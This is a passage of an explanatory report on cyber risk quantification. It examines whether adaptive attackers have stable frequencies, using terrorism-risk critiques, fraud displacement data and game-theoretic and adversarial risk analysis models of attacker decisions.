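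With the exclusion, an insurer no longer has to estimate how often states attack, but it does have to identify who carried out a particular attack. That can be hard, since governments deny involvement and sometimes work through criminals. Lloyd's therefore requires the exclusion's wording to include a robust basis for attributing an attack to a state. An insurer and its customer may still disagree about the evidence, and a large claim could depend on the outcome.

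Caps and exclusions also leave the loss with the customer. Under the $100,000 sub-limit, each firm that uses the poisoned assistant could bear up to $1.9 million that the full policy would have paid. Snape (2026) warns in *Cyber's soft market is masking a coverage squeeze* that today's low premiums may hide such terms from businesses that depend on outside technology. Those firms still have to decide how much to spend on protection, but they can't get a rate for these events from the insurer's price.

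## Why might an adaptive attacker have no stable frequency?

An insurer can raise its prices after attackers change their behavior, but a defender deciding what to protect has to anticipate the change. Some critics argue that an estimated rate doesn't help the defender do this if the attacker is adaptive, meaning that whether, when and where the attacker acts depends on what the defender does or believes.

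The strongest version of the argument comes from research on terrorism. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) often calculated risk as threat (the probability of an attack) × vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) × consequence (the resulting loss). FAIR multiplies three very similar factors. Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that this formula can lead a defender to protect the wrong targets, even if the experts who supply the probabilities are well trained, unbiased and calibrated.

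### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In one of Brown and Cox's three opening cases, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and carries out the middle one. The attacks the experts considered most likely therefore have no chance of happening. The experts can't fix this by moving the middle attack to the top, because a different attack would then be in the middle. No ranking the attacker can see will be right, although a secret one could be.

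Another attacker doesn't know which attacks would work but assumes that the defender's experts do, so it carries out whichever attack they rank as most likely to succeed. Any ranking then comes true, and the defender could do just as well by ranking the attacks at random. The experts might give both attackers the same ranking based on the same evidence, and its accuracy would depend entirely on the attacker's decision rule, which the formula omits.

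A patient attacker can wait for a good opportunity without seeing the ranking. Suppose the chance that an attack would succeed changes from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. An attacker who acts as soon as the chance reaches 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who holds out for 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. If the defender hired people to test the defenses on random days, they would succeed half the time, which underestimates the success rate of both attackers.

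The patient attacker's rate can still be stable, at about one attack every ten days, as long as the attacker's patience and the way the defenses vary don't change. The defender can then measure the rate by counting attacks. The defender makes a mistake only by estimating the chance of success without considering when the attacker would choose to act.

The other two cases require an attacker who can see the defender's analysis or guess its contents. Few criminals will read a firm's FAIR analysis, but they can see some of its effects, because anyone can scan the firm's network from outside for neglected systems.

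### An attacker who learns more than the defender

In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the defender's analysis. The attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. If the defender does nothing, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which would cut its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which would cut the toll of either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding.

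A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, and it therefore recommends preparing only for B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker goes ahead with B. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which still has a 30% chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is then

Preparing only for B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

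Preparing for both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The conventional recommendation results in 36,000 deaths, even though it was based on the correct chances of success. It relied on a prediction of the attacker's choice from what the defender knew, but the attacker would know more by the time of the attack.

The probability of attack A was 0 in the conventional analysis and is 0.4 if the attacker can check B. If the attacker can check both plans, and prefers A when both would work, the probability is 0.3. Attack B then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which leaves a 28% chance of no attack. (Brown and Cox's summary sentence gives the values for A as 0.3, 0.4 or 1, but the 1 is a misprint for 0.)

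A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out can't tell which of these values is right. Brown and Cox use the term "uncertainty set" for the range of probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. The table shows the expected deaths in each case.

| What the attacker can check | Probability of attack A | Probability of attack B | Expected deaths, preparing only for B | Expected deaths, preparing for both |
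|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Preparing for both plans has the better worst case, which is how Brown and Cox recommend choosing when no single probability is justified.

Sometimes the attacker's research doesn't affect which plan they choose. Suppose it would put B's chance of success at either 40% or 80%, and A's at either 25% or 35%. B would be the better plan in every case, so the conventional prediction would be correct.

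Brown and Cox also suggest that better information for attackers can reduce the threat, because an attacker who learns that both plans would fail won't attack at all. That reduces the number of attacks, but not the number of deaths. An attacker who can't check either plan always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can check both plans attacks only 72% of the time but always succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. A defender who measured the danger by counting attacks would think it had fallen when it had risen.

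The example shows that a probability can mislead if it ignores what the attacker will know, but not that the defender must do without probabilities. The 0.4 is a probability, and the defender can calculate it by working out what the attacker could learn. A defender who isn't sure what the attacker could learn may need only a rough estimate. If the attacker can check either plan B or nothing, preparing only for B is better when the chance that the attacker can check nothing is above 37.5%. A defender who is fairly confident that the attacker can check B doesn't need to know whether that chance is 5% or 25%.

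### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying the factors in FAIR can give badly wrong results when they are related, for example when only the most skilled criminals attack. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticized DHS's formula for not adjusting for such correlations. These correlations can even reverse a ranking, so that anyone following the formula would spend money on the safer of two targets.

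Suppose a port has a 10% chance of being attacked in a given year, and an attack on it would succeed half the time. A power station has the same chance of being attacked, but its defenses are weak for half the year and strong for the other half. An attack would succeed 80% of the time when they are weak and never when they are strong, so its vulnerability averages 40%. The formula gives a 5% chance of a successful attack on the port and 4% on the power station. But if attackers can tell when the power station's defenses are weak and attack only then, the chance of a successful attack on it is actually 8%.

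Brown and Cox give another example, with invented records of past attacks by two kinds of attacker.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

B is about twice as likely as A to succeed for each kind of attacker. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who has only that row will strengthen the defenses against A. If that drives everyone to B, and both groups keep their success rates there, the share of all attacks that succeed will rise from 29% to 49%.

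The example doesn't explain why elite attackers would choose A 1,000 times if they knew that B was easier. They may have had another reason, such as a larger reward, and some of them might keep choosing A for that reason even after the defenses improve. The 91% also comes from only eleven attacks. Still, the defender needs to know who carried out the past attacks, and why they chose A or B, before using the success rates to predict what a new defense will do.

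Actuaries have made a similar complaint about insurance models. *Know your cyber blind spots* (Harner, Beck and Fleisher, 2020) objects that frequency-severity models treat the number of attacks and their size as independent, although a strategic attacker may link them on purpose. In its example, hackers working for a government carry out many minor attacks to gather information and create a false sense of security, then launch a major one. An actuary could model the link if it showed up in past claims, but the victim's records would contain only minor incidents until the major attack happened.

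### Are probabilities still useful?

Brown and Cox joined a dispute that began over bioterrorism. In 2006, DHS assessed the risk from 28 biological agents, using experts' estimates of the probability of each choice a terrorist might make. In a 2008 review, a committee of the US National Research Council called it "inappropriate" to rely exclusively on such estimates for an intelligent adversary. The committee wanted the analysis to derive these probabilities from the terrorists' goals and what they could observe, instead of taking them as inputs. It also advised DHS to stop modeling repeated attacks, partly because every assumption in the model would change after the first attack.

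Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, replied that all probabilities depend on what people know at the time. Analysts can estimate the chance of an attack given current defenses and intelligence about terrorist groups, then estimate it again when the defenses change. For example, they might lower the estimated chance that terrorists will fire a missile at an airliner once airliners carry missile defenses. Ezell and colleagues saw no fundamental difference between this and estimating the chance of a natural disaster.

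They also argued that people who avoid numbers still judge probabilities, but communicate those judgments badly. In 1951, US intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, had meant a 65% chance, but State Department staff had assumed something much lower. When Kent asked the other analysts what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

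This is a good argument for stating probabilities, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. To revise an estimate after changing the defenses, analysts need to know whether attackers have noticed the change, which Ezell and colleagues admit is nearly impossible to determine. They suggest showing decision makers both the original and revised estimates. A defender also needs to know how attackers will respond to a new defense before paying for it, when attackers have nothing to respond to yet.

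Ezell later objected that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of facts that only the terrorists know. They also defended their simple examples by pointing out that one counterexample disproves a general claim. However, a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula fails.

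Brown and Cox cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts as empirical evidence that experts' probabilities for such events are slightly less useful than random guesses. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because carefully selected and trained people did much better than chance on questions about world politics in forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped run in the following decade.

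Brown and Cox gave a better example, a US military project to predict political crises. Its developers found that a simple model that relied heavily on whether a crisis was already under way could nearly meet their targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Such a model misses the start and end of every conflict. A cyber forecast that repeats last year's count can look accurate for the same reason.

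In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), another National Academies committee accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break risk into parts, but rejected multiplying them to calculate the risk of terrorism. The committee thought analysts could in principle handle correlations by estimating each factor conditional on the others. Feedback was a harder problem, because a decision that changes one factor also changes the others.

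The committee did not raise this objection to DHS's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which use the same formula and which it considered close to the state of the art. It quoted Norman Rasmussen, who had led a well-known study of nuclear reactor safety that assumed failures are random. Rasmussen wrote in 1976 that for deliberate human action "such an assumption is surely not valid".

The same compromise would work for FAIR, as long as analysts reconsidered the probability of action whenever the defenses changed.

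### Crowds of attackers

Terrorism analysts often worry about a few groups choosing among a few prominent targets, but most cybercrime involves far more attackers and targets. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that two billion internet users can't each face a determined attacker, because there are far too few attackers. Even two million would be outnumbered a thousand to one. This helps explain why most people ignore most security advice yet are rarely harmed.

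Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost little more as the attacker adds targets, from attacks that require effort for each target. Bulk phishing is scalable, but researching a particular manager to write a convincing email is not. An attacker who knows your dog's name might be able to guess your password, but *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains that finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

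Attackers who choose their victims individually also have to work out who is worth attacking. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Targeted attackers therefore do best when a few victims are much richer than the rest and the attacker can see who they are, according to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*.

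The need to make a profit also slows mass attackers. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, reasoned that writing a new exploit (a program that uses a software flaw) is expensive, so attackers keep using an old one until too few vulnerable machines remain. They tested this on about two million records of attacks detected by the security company Symantec. Mass attackers generally used only one exploit for each version of a program. When the same kind of machine was attacked 1,000 days apart, the attackers still used the same exploits in about 20% of cases.

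Mass attackers do adapt, but to the whole population of targets. A gang that sends the same attack to a million machines won't notice when one firm fixes the flaw, but will need a new exploit if most firms fix it. A single firm can therefore often assume that mass attackers will keep trying at the same rate whatever it does, so FAIR's multiplication works reasonably well for these attacks. A government or insurer that changes the defenses of thousands of firms can't safely assume this.

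This evidence comes from a period when people had to write exploits by hand. AI tools that make exploits easier to write would weaken the main reason mass attackers change slowly, so past counts might go out of date sooner.

### Where attacks go when defenses improve

Some attackers can see a defense before they act and go elsewhere. Payment card fraud is a well-documented example. Banks in many countries added chips to cards because chips are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes. As the United Kingdom completed the change, losses from counterfeit cards fell to £47.6 million by 2010 and £24.2 million in 2017, according to King (2019). Between 2010 and 2017, losses from lost or stolen cards rose by nearly 110%, to £92.5 million. This increase of about £48 million was twice the fall in counterfeiting losses over the same period. King found it surprising because British cards also require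 a PIN, which is supposed to stop thieves from using them. Total in-person fraud still remained low because counterfeiting had fallen so far.

Criminals also moved online, where a chip offers no protection. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that the fraud rate for payments made without the physical card rose significantly in many countries immediately after they adopted chips. Growth in online shopping alone doesn't explain the rise, because this is a rate and not a total.

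The American figures are less clear. Chip payments grew from under 5% of in-person card transactions in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, according to the Kansas City Fed. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) found that online fraud rates for debit cards kept rising from 2021 to 2023. But in-person fraud rates fell on one type of payment network and rose on the other, which is hard to explain if chips simply drove criminals from shops to the internet.

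Law enforcement can also move attacks from one country to another. Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang studied the Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty unveiled in 2001. They found that it helped the countries that signed it but shifted some of the crime to countries that hadn't, according to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2017).

These cases are good evidence that some attackers shift targets when defenses improve. They don't show what fraction do, because national totals don't separate criminals who moved from new ones who would have started anyway. Displacement is unlikely to be complete, because criminals presumably chose the most profitable targets first, and some may give up when they have to settle for worse ones.

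If attackers do move, the benefit of a defense depends on how many other firms have it. Suppose gangs make 1,000 attacks a year on 1,000 similar firms, and they avoid firms with a second login step while there are others to attack. The first firm to add the step goes from one attack a year to almost none, and attacks on each of the other 999 barely increase. If all 1,000 firms add it, the gangs have no easier targets left, and each firm could again face one attack a year. The login step would still stop some of those attacks, but it would no longer send them elsewhere. An insurer that studied only the first few adopters would overestimate the benefit of requiring the step for every customer.

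For ordinary criminals, the objection therefore applies to predictions of what a new defense will achieve, but it is much weaker against estimates of how many attacks to expect if defenses stay roughly as they are. Yearly ransomware totals, for example, changed much less than the gangs did.

### Determined attackers who learn

The objection is strongest for a single attacker who wants one particular target. A power company worried about sabotage by one foreign intelligence service doesn't have many attackers to average over. It can list what the service might find out and work out what it would do in each case, but this gives the company an uncertainty set rather than a rate. Whether a rate can be estimated depends on how many attackers there are and how independent they are, not on how determined they are. If hundreds of determined groups chose their targets separately, an insurer with thousands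 of customers could still count their attacks to estimate a rate.

A determined attacker can also try again, and FAIR's multiplication doesn't work if each attempt changes the odds of the next. Lohn (2026) notes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that when today's networks of hijacked computers repeat the same attack on one target, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed. A million copies of an attack may therefore be little more dangerous than one.

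AI could change this by making every attempt different. Suppose a target has n layers of defense, each of which fails with probability p, and an attack must get through all of them. If N attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With ten layers of defense that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of success. Five million attempts would almost certainly succeed, but 27 layers of the same quality would bring the chance back down to 0.1%. In this model, the attacker's chance of success is the same on each attempt, so the defender can still multiply attempts by susceptibility.

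An attacker who learns may have no stable rate of success. If there are 15 layers of defense that each stop 95% of attempts, an attacker who has to get through all of them at once would need about 33 billion billion attempts on average. An attacker who can work on the layers one at a time, and remembers how to get past each one, would need only about 300. After 100 attempts, the defender would have seen no successful attacks and might conclude that the defenses were excellent, even though the attacker would typically have learned to get past five of the layers.

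The defender's best hope is to notice the attacker and repair the broken layers. Lohn calculates that if each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, there is less than a 5% chance that any of 100,000 such attackers will succeed. This assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts. Some will need far fewer, giving the defender fewer chances to catch them. Allowing for this variation raises each attacker's chance of success from about 1 in 2 million to about 1 in 22,000, so at least one of the 100,000 would almost certainly succeed.

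This correction doesn't change Lohn's broader conclusion that a modest number of extra defenses can offset a huge increase in attacks. With 30 layers instead of 15, the chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers succeeds would be about 1 in 5,000. The layers would have to be independent, though, and an attacker who stole an administrator's password might get past several at once.

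## Can the attacker's decision be modeled instead?

FAIR requires the probability that an attacker will act but gives no equation for it. If attackers respond to defenses, an analyst could try to calculate that probability from what an attacker wants and knows. In game theory, the analyst does this by assuming that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs and that the attacker always picks the best option. Other methods require weaker assumptions. Quantal response allows for mistakes by the attacker, adversarial risk analysis allows for a defender who is unsure of the payoffs, and robust optimization requires only a range of attack probabilities.

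*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented example simple enough to solve in all four ways. A company worth €7 million chooses one of ten levels of protection, numbered 0 to 9. Level 0 costs €50,000, and each further level adds €50,000. An attacker sees the choice and then decides whether to attack. A successful attack wipes out the company's value and earns the attacker €1.97 million after expenses, while a failed attack costs the attacker €530,000. Attacks succeed 50% of the time against level 0, 10% against level 7, 5% against level 8 and 1% against level 9.

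### Game theory: known payoffs

Because the attacker moves second, the company can work out the attacker's best response to each level of protection, then pick the level that leaves the company best off given that response. Game theorists call this setup a Stackelberg game.

The best response depends on the attacker's appetite for risk. Ekin and colleagues value a gain of c million euros at exp(k × c), where a higher k makes a big win more tempting compared with a loss. An attacker with k near zero cares only about the average gain and attacks if the chance of success is above 21%. At k = 1, a 6.3% chance is enough. A success is then worth 7.17 to the attacker, a failure 0.59, and staying home 1, so the value of attacking is

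Against level 7: 0.10 × 7.17 + 0.90 × 0.59 = 1.25

Against level 8: 0.05 × 7.17 + 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.92

The attacker therefore attacks at level 7 but not at level 8, so level 8 is the company's best choice. Moving from level 7 to level 8 cuts the probability of an attack from 100% to zero. An analyst who kept that probability at 100% would think the extra €50,000 only halved the chance of a loss.

Deterrence can make partial security spending a poor investment. In the model from *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the defender often does best by going "all in", reducing its vulnerability until the attacker no longer finds any effort worthwhile. For some starting levels of vulnerability, the only other choice worth considering is to spend nothing.

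The drawback is that the company has to know k. Ekin and colleagues varied the attacker's appetite for risk and beliefs about success 10,000 times. Level 8 remained the best choice in only 25% of cases, and level 9 was best in 42%. In the worst case, keeping level 8 gave the company 42.5% less expected utility than the best choice would have.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) lists wider objections to standard game theory. The theory assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, but criminals conceal theirs. People in experiments often don't choose as the theory predicts. A game can also have several equilibria (combinations of choices that neither side would want to change alone), and the theory may not predict which one will occur.

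Banks and colleagues don't consider any of these objections decisive, and game theory has been used in practice. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that Los Angeles International Airport randomized its security with ARMOR, a program based on a Stackelberg game. An attacker who studies a random schedule can learn how often guards visit each place, but not where they will be tomorrow.

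### Quantal response: attackers who make mistakes

An attacker who misjudges the odds might attack level 8 anyway. Quantal response models allow for this by making better options more likely but never certain. In the terms of *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024), players "better respond" instead of best-responding. The usual formula is

Probability of choosing option j = exp(λ × U_j) / the sum of exp(λ × U) over all options

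Here U_j is the expected utility of option j, and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks better options. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best option.

With λ = 10 and k still equal to 1, the probability of an attack is 92% at level 7, 31% at level 8 and 3% at level 9. The company should now choose level 9, because spending another €50,000 reduces its expected loss from attacks by about €105,000. But the probability at level 8 would be 48% with λ = 1 and 2% with λ = 50. The analyst needs records of past choices to estimate λ, and few firms have such records for potential attackers.

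Rahman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of 16 servers and devices with real software flaws, where the defender places decoys to trap attackers. They also tried a smaller network and two ways of scoring the flaws. Planning for error-prone attackers worked better than planning for perfect ones in all 144 combinations, even when the defender assumed the wrong λ. Standard game theory assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between targets will pick the one the defender prefers. Such ties are common in a network with three identical servers, and the assumption makes the defenses look better than they are.

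In the version Rahman and colleagues describe in most detail, the advantage was at most 0.49 points on a loss of about 77, or under 1%. Their headline gains of 46% to 175% come from separate simulations that rescaled the payoffs. The method also did slightly worse against attackers who nearly always chose the best target. In the smaller network, a moderately error-prone attacker did the most damage, probably because a perfect attacker is easier to predict and a random one wastes effort.

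These attackers were all simulated, but Rahman and colleagues cite experiments with human participants that supported quantal response, and a patrol-scheduling program called PROTECT has used it in the field.

### Adversarial risk analysis: uncertain payoffs

Adversarial risk analysis derives the probability of an attack from the defender's beliefs about the attacker's aims, knowledge and options. The defender gives each of these a probability distribution rather than a single value.

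For each possible defense d, the analyst draws one utility function U and one set of beliefs P about what an attack would achieve. Together these describe one attacker the defender might be facing. The analyst then solves the problem as that attacker would, by finding the option a with the highest expected utility:

Expected utility of a = the sum, over all outcomes s, of U(a, s) × P(s | a, d)

After repeating this for thousands of draws, the analyst reads off the attack probability:

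p(a | d) = draws in which a is the attacker's best option / total draws

Finally, the analyst uses these probabilities to find the defense with the best expected result for the defender.

Suppose the attacker knows the true chances of success, and the company thinks k is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2. The expected total cost below is the cost of protection plus the expected loss from attacks.

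| Protection level | Chance that an attack succeeds | Share of draws in which the attacker attacks | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 97% | €1.66 million |
| 6 | 15% | 84% | €1.23 million |
| 7 | 10% | 67% | €0.87 million |
| 8 | 5% | 42% | €0.60 million |
| 9 | 1% | 0% | €0.50 million |

Attacking level 8 is worthwhile only if k is above about 1.15, which is true in 42% of draws. Attacking level 9 is never worthwhile, so the company should choose level 9. Ekin and colleagues also let the attacker's beliefs about success vary and got the same recommendation, even when they made those beliefs much more uncertain.

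The 42% could fill the gap in FAIR because it is a probability of action that falls when the defenses improve. The analyst would still need the contact frequency to turn it into a yearly rate. If the draws describe differences among many attackers, about 42% of those who come across the company will attack, but if they describe uncertainty about one attacker who gets ten chances, that attacker will probably attack every time or not at all.

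An attacker might not maximize expected utility. Banks and colleagues call the defender's uncertainty about how the attacker decides "concept uncertainty", and they let the analyst divide the probability among several decision rules. For example, an analyst might assign a one-third chance each to the attacker acting without strategy, looking one step ahead, and following game theory. If neither side sees the other's choice, the defender also has to estimate what the attacker expects the defender to do. Each side could keep reasoning about the other's expectations forever, but studies suggest that people rarely go beyond two steps.

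When the attacker sees the defense first, adversarial risk analysis gives the same answer as a Bayesian game, a game-theory model in which players have private information. But adversarial risk analysis has more realistic requirements. It needs only the defender's own beliefs, whereas a Bayesian game assumes that both sides know the distribution the private information comes from.

The number of calculations needed to model an attacker's decision can grow quickly with the number of targets. In *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, El-Amine (2021) considered a defender and an attacker who each divide their resources among several targets. An exact solution took about a million calculations for two targets and 10 quadrillion for five, so larger problems require approximations.

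### A hostile competitor

In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues applied the method to a Spanish document-management firm with 60 staff, using simplified and disguised data. The attacker is a competitor that can flood the firm's website with traffic up to 30 times a year to knock it offline and win the firm's customers.

With no protection, the competitor always attacked, and its best plan averaged about 28 attacks. Protection that absorbs 10 gigabits of traffic per second reduced the average to about 21, but the chance of at least one attack was still 100%. A service that absorbs 1,000 gigabits per second and costs €12,000 reduced that chance to zero. Rios Insua and colleagues recommended this service, together with a firewall, a fire-protection system and insurance.

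The model predicts that a competitor is certain to attack any unprotected firm, which is hard to believe. The prediction follows from the assumed payoffs, which make the attack very profitable. Thirty outages of four hours each would bring the competitor between €0.9 million and €1.5 million of the firm's business for about €24,000 in expenses. The competitor would have a 6% chance of getting caught, which would cost it about €2.4 million. The model also leaves out competitors who wouldn't commit a crime at any price. If the analyst thought there was a 95% chance that the competitor was honest, the probability of an attack on the unprotected firm would fall from 100% to 5%.

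### An insider with access

Insiders are harder to defend against because the organization has already trusted them with access. In *Insider threat modeling*, Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) imagined an organization that collects data and can choose one of three defenses: software that detects unusual activity, security training, or random audits. An employee sees which defense it chose and carries out a small, medium or large attack. The organization then decides whether to upgrade its defenses. The model assumes there will be an attack, so it estimates the attack's size rather than its probability.

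Joshi and colleagues first guessed the probabilities of the three attack sizes directly. They then specified distributions for how much the insider values each result and for what the insider believes about the chances of success, getting caught, and an upgrade. For example, the insider believes that a large attack has about a 5% chance of success against detection software and a 70% chance against training. They took 1,000 draws from these distributions and got probabilities quite different from their direct guesses.

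| Defense | Guessed: small, medium, large | Modeled: small, medium, large |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software | 80%, 15%, 5% | 7%, 9%, 84% |
| Security training | 20%, 60%, 20% | 50%, 19%, 31% |
| Random audits | 50%, 40%, 10% | 20%, 10%, 70% |

The difference changed the recommendation. Training was the best defense under the guessed probabilities, and detection software was best under the modeled ones.

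Oddly, the 84% arises because a large attack will almost certainly fail, which is the outcome the insider prefers. In the tables, the insider most wants the organization to leave its defenses as they are, and expects an upgrade after a successful large attack but not after a failed one. On a scale from −100 to 100, a large attack on an organization with detection software is therefore worth about 80 to the insider if it fails and about −50 if it succeeds.

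Joshi and colleagues probably didn't intend this, since they wrote that the attacker is better off succeeding. Readers can at least see the mistake in the tables, whereas the direct guess of 80% for small attacks came with no reasoning to check.

The recommendation also depends on what the model includes. Joshi and colleagues added workplace culture to a second version, assuming that employees who feel watched are less likely to report suspicious behavior. In that version, training was the best defense under both sets of probabilities.

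### Robust optimization: only a range

If the company can't justify any distribution for the attacker's motives, it can choose the level with the smallest worst-case loss over a range of attack probabilities, as Brown and Cox did with their uncertainty set. For a range of 0% to 100%, the worst-case expected cost is €1.1 million at level 7, €800,000 at level 8 and €570,000 at level 9. The table compares this approach with the other three.

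| Method | Assumption about the attacker | Chance of attack at levels 7, 8 and 9 | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | k = 1, no mistakes | 100%, 0%, 0% | 8 |
| Quantal response | k = 1, λ = 10 | 92%, 31%, 3% | 9 |
| Adversarial risk analysis | k between 0 and 2, no mistakes | 67%, 42%, 0% | 9 |
| Robust optimization | None | Anything from 0% to 100% | 9 |

The company still has to choose the range. If it were sure that the chance of an attack was at most 10% at both levels, level 8 would have the smaller worst case, at €485,000 compared with €507,000. A wide range is easier to justify, but it can lead a company to buy expensive protection against attacks nobody would attempt.

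In *A Robust Stackelberg Game for Cyber-Security Investment in Networked Control Systems* (2021), a defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget prepares for a full-strength attack on every part of the system. This defender never does better than one who knows the budget, and may do worse. Other robust methods protect against less. MATCH, described in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), starts from the attacker's best option and limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker does something else. An insurer's cap on payouts is simpler, since it limits the insurer's loss whatever the attacker does.

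### From guessing rates to guessing motives

Except for robust optimization, these methods replace a guess about the attack rate with guesses about the attacker's motives. This is an improvement if motives are more stable than attack rates. For example, a thief wants money both before and after a firm adds a second login step, so a model of the thief's decision can estimate the step's effect in a way that a count of past attacks can't.

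But the defender can't observe motives directly, and the results can depend heavily on what it assumes about them. If the company in the example thought k was between 0 and 1, instead of between 0 and 2, the probability of an attack at level 8 would fall from 42% to zero, and level 8 would be the best choice. If it thought k was between 0 and 3, the probability would be 62% at level 8 and 29% at level 9.

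A rough answer may still be good enough. If level 9 deters the attacker completely, it is worth the extra €50,000 whenever the chance of an attack at level 8 is above about 14%. Analysts can look for such thresholds by varying their assumptions. Rios Insua and colleagues recommended these checks for the document-management firm, where many inputs were pure judgment and the best options scored almost the same. Joshi and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet fully developed them for adversarial risk analysis.

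There is little evidence from real attacks. El-Amine found that most published uses of adversarial risk analysis were "toy" examples. The most extensive use was a study for a railway operator worried about pickpockets and fare evaders. That study shows that analysts can use the method for a paying client, but it does not show whether the attack probabilities were right.

### Does modeling a decision improve the forecast?

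Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested whether people can forecast someone's choice better by breaking the judgment into parts. In April 2019, they asked 96 people in Spain about three events that might happen in the next 30 days: Theresa May calling an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive announcing a marijuana-based drink, and Rafael Nadal playing in a hard-court competition.

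Participants first estimated the probability of each event directly. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the decision-maker would act, and the actual chance of success. Gomez and colleagues combined the last two estimates in four ways. One, a strict rule, assumes that people always act when the actual chance is above their minimum and never when it is below. The other three make action more likely as the actual chance rises relative to the minimum. Suppose a participant thought May would call an election if she had at least a 60% chance of winning, but that her actual chance was 50%. The strict rule gives a 0% chance of an election, while a quantal response formula gives 48%.

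The three softer rules gave better forecasts on average than the participants' direct estimates, and the strict rule gave worse ones. This is evidence against predicting an attacker's choice with certainty, as the game theory solution does, at least when the inputs are ordinary people's guesses.

Even with the softer rules, about half of the forecasts scored worse than answering 50%. The improvement may also have come from making the forecasts less extreme rather than better informed. The quantal response formula in this experiment can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%, so it would improve overconfident people's scores even if their estimates of the parts were worthless. Researchers could test this by moving the direct estimates toward 50% by a similar amount and checking whether they improve as much.

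There is better evidence that thinking about the parts helped some participants. After estimating the parts, participants could revise their direct forecasts. Most did not, but the revised forecasts were more accurate than the originals. Gomez and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which acting out a conflict predicted people's decisions better than game theory or unaided judgment.

The experiment covered only three events, and none of the people involved was an attacker. Participants could read about May's election prospects in any newspaper, but a firm usually knows much less about the gang or employee who might attack it.

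## How have these methods been applied to AI misuse and AI insurance?

To estimate how often people will use AI to attack others, forecasters have to judge both what attackers want and how much AI will help them. Counts of past attacks are of little help because most of those attackers had weaker AI or none. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made one of the most detailed attempts to make such estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

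### From a test score to a yearly loss

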